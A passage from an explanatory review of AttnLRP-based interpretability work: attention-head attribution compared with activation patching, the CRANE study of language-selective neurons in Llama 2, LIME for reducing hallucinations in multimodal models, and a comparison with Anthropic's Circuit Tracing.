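Setting components to zero can put a model in an unfamiliar state, so Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching for all 1,024 heads, using 200 prompts from the recipient task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and all the signs matched. AttnLRP's coefficients found most of the important heads in this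 task, but the comparison did not include plain gradients, which also did well on attention outputs in several of the *RelP* models.

The scores explain a single logit, so they miss heads that help mainly by suppressing competing answers. The softmax constants also absorbed about 2.3 percent of the relevance per layer, with larger losses in late layers. These losses add up as relevance moves back through the layers, so an early head can look less important than a late one partly because less relevance reaches it.

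The advantage over patching is speed. On question-answering passages, the backward pass took 129 seconds in total, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

### Neurons for a language

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP to look for feed-forward neurons that Llama 2 needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. They computed the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance scores in each language. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. They selected neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others, rather than simply those with the highest average relevance. They then set the selected neurons to zero. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language. The random sets contain the same number of neurons.

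| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English set | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese set | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, size of Chinese set | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, size of Vietnamese set | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Le and Li conclude that the neurons are selective for a language without being exclusive to it. The Vietnamese set fits that description best, since it reduced accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and by less in the other two languages. But the drop in English was still 10.6 points, almost as much as the English set caused. The Chinese set was not selective for Chinese, since it did less damage to Chinese than random neurons did, and more damage to Vietnamese than to Chinese.

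The results were different for free-form answers. Masking the Chinese set clearly lowered Chinese scores, but masking the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese scores less than masking either of the other sets did. The unmasked model scored only 1.9 to 3.2 out of 10 on these questions, so scores had little room to fall. The most encouraging result came from masking the same Vietnamese set in the chat version of the model, without a new search. Vietnamese accuracy fell from 40.7 to 28.7 percent, while English accuracy fell only from 47.2 to 44.3 percent.

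The interventions show that AttnLRP scores can identify neurons that affect the model's output, but they do not confirm that the method reliably separates languages. The selection step may be the weakness, because kurtosis ignores the average size of the relevance, so a neuron that barely contributes can be selected if a few of its scores stand out. A natural comparison would be to rank neurons by the difference in their average relevance between languages.

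### Changing relevance during generation

Relevance can also be a target for changing the model's behaviour. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* introduces LIME (unrelated to the older explanation method of that name), which is meant to stop models from describing things that are not in an image or recording. It scores input tokens by relevance, then adjusts the keys and values inside the model.

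Before the model produces each word, LIME uses AttnLRP to divide the word's logit among the input tokens. It then adds small changes to the keys and values in every layer, chosen to increase the relevance of image or audio tokens relative to text. A penalty keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones. The method takes seven optimization steps per word and discards the changes before the next word. Each step differentiates through the relevance calculation, so generation requires considerably more computation.

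On yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image, the method raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. The best competing method reached 87.0 percent, and OPERA, which adjusts attention, reached 84.2. In image descriptions, the share of sentences mentioning an absent object fell from 52.0 to 42.7 percent. Recall of the objects that were present also fell, from 75.2 to 72.0 percent, so some of the improvement may come from less detailed descriptions. On Qwen-VL-Chat, hallucinations fell slightly and recall rose.

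The share of relevance on the image rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and more of it fell inside the bounding box of the object in question. The method optimizes this share, so its increase is not independent evidence that the model uses the image more. The better answers are independent evidence that the AttnLRP signal is useful, but they do not show that the scores correctly measure the model's reliance on the image, since changes to keys and values might help for other reasons. Running the same optimization with gradient × input or attention weights in place of relevance would show how much the LRP rules contribute.

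### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) simplifies the model in a similar way to LRP, though it does not use LRP itself. It replaces the feed-forward layers with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using more interpretable features. It then draws a graph of how these features influence one another and the output on a given prompt. The main demonstrations use an 18-layer language model.

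According to *Paper of the Day*, a reader's summary of the work, the method holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators constant for each prompt. CP-LRP freezes the same two terms. With them fixed, every direct influence of one feature on another is linear, so the graph can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources. CP-LRP instead propagates relevance through the original feed-forward layers, so it needs a rule for their activation functions.

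Because both methods freeze attention, neither explains why a head attended to a particular position. The graph can show only what information the head moved, a limitation that Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* notes. In the earlier example about Ben's pet, a graph could show "dog" reaching the final position, but not that the head attended to "dog" because of the second "Ben". Changing features and observing the effects can confirm the links in the graph, but explaining why the head attended there requires a method that also follows the queries and keys. AttnLRP does follow them, though only weakly when the softmax is saturated.
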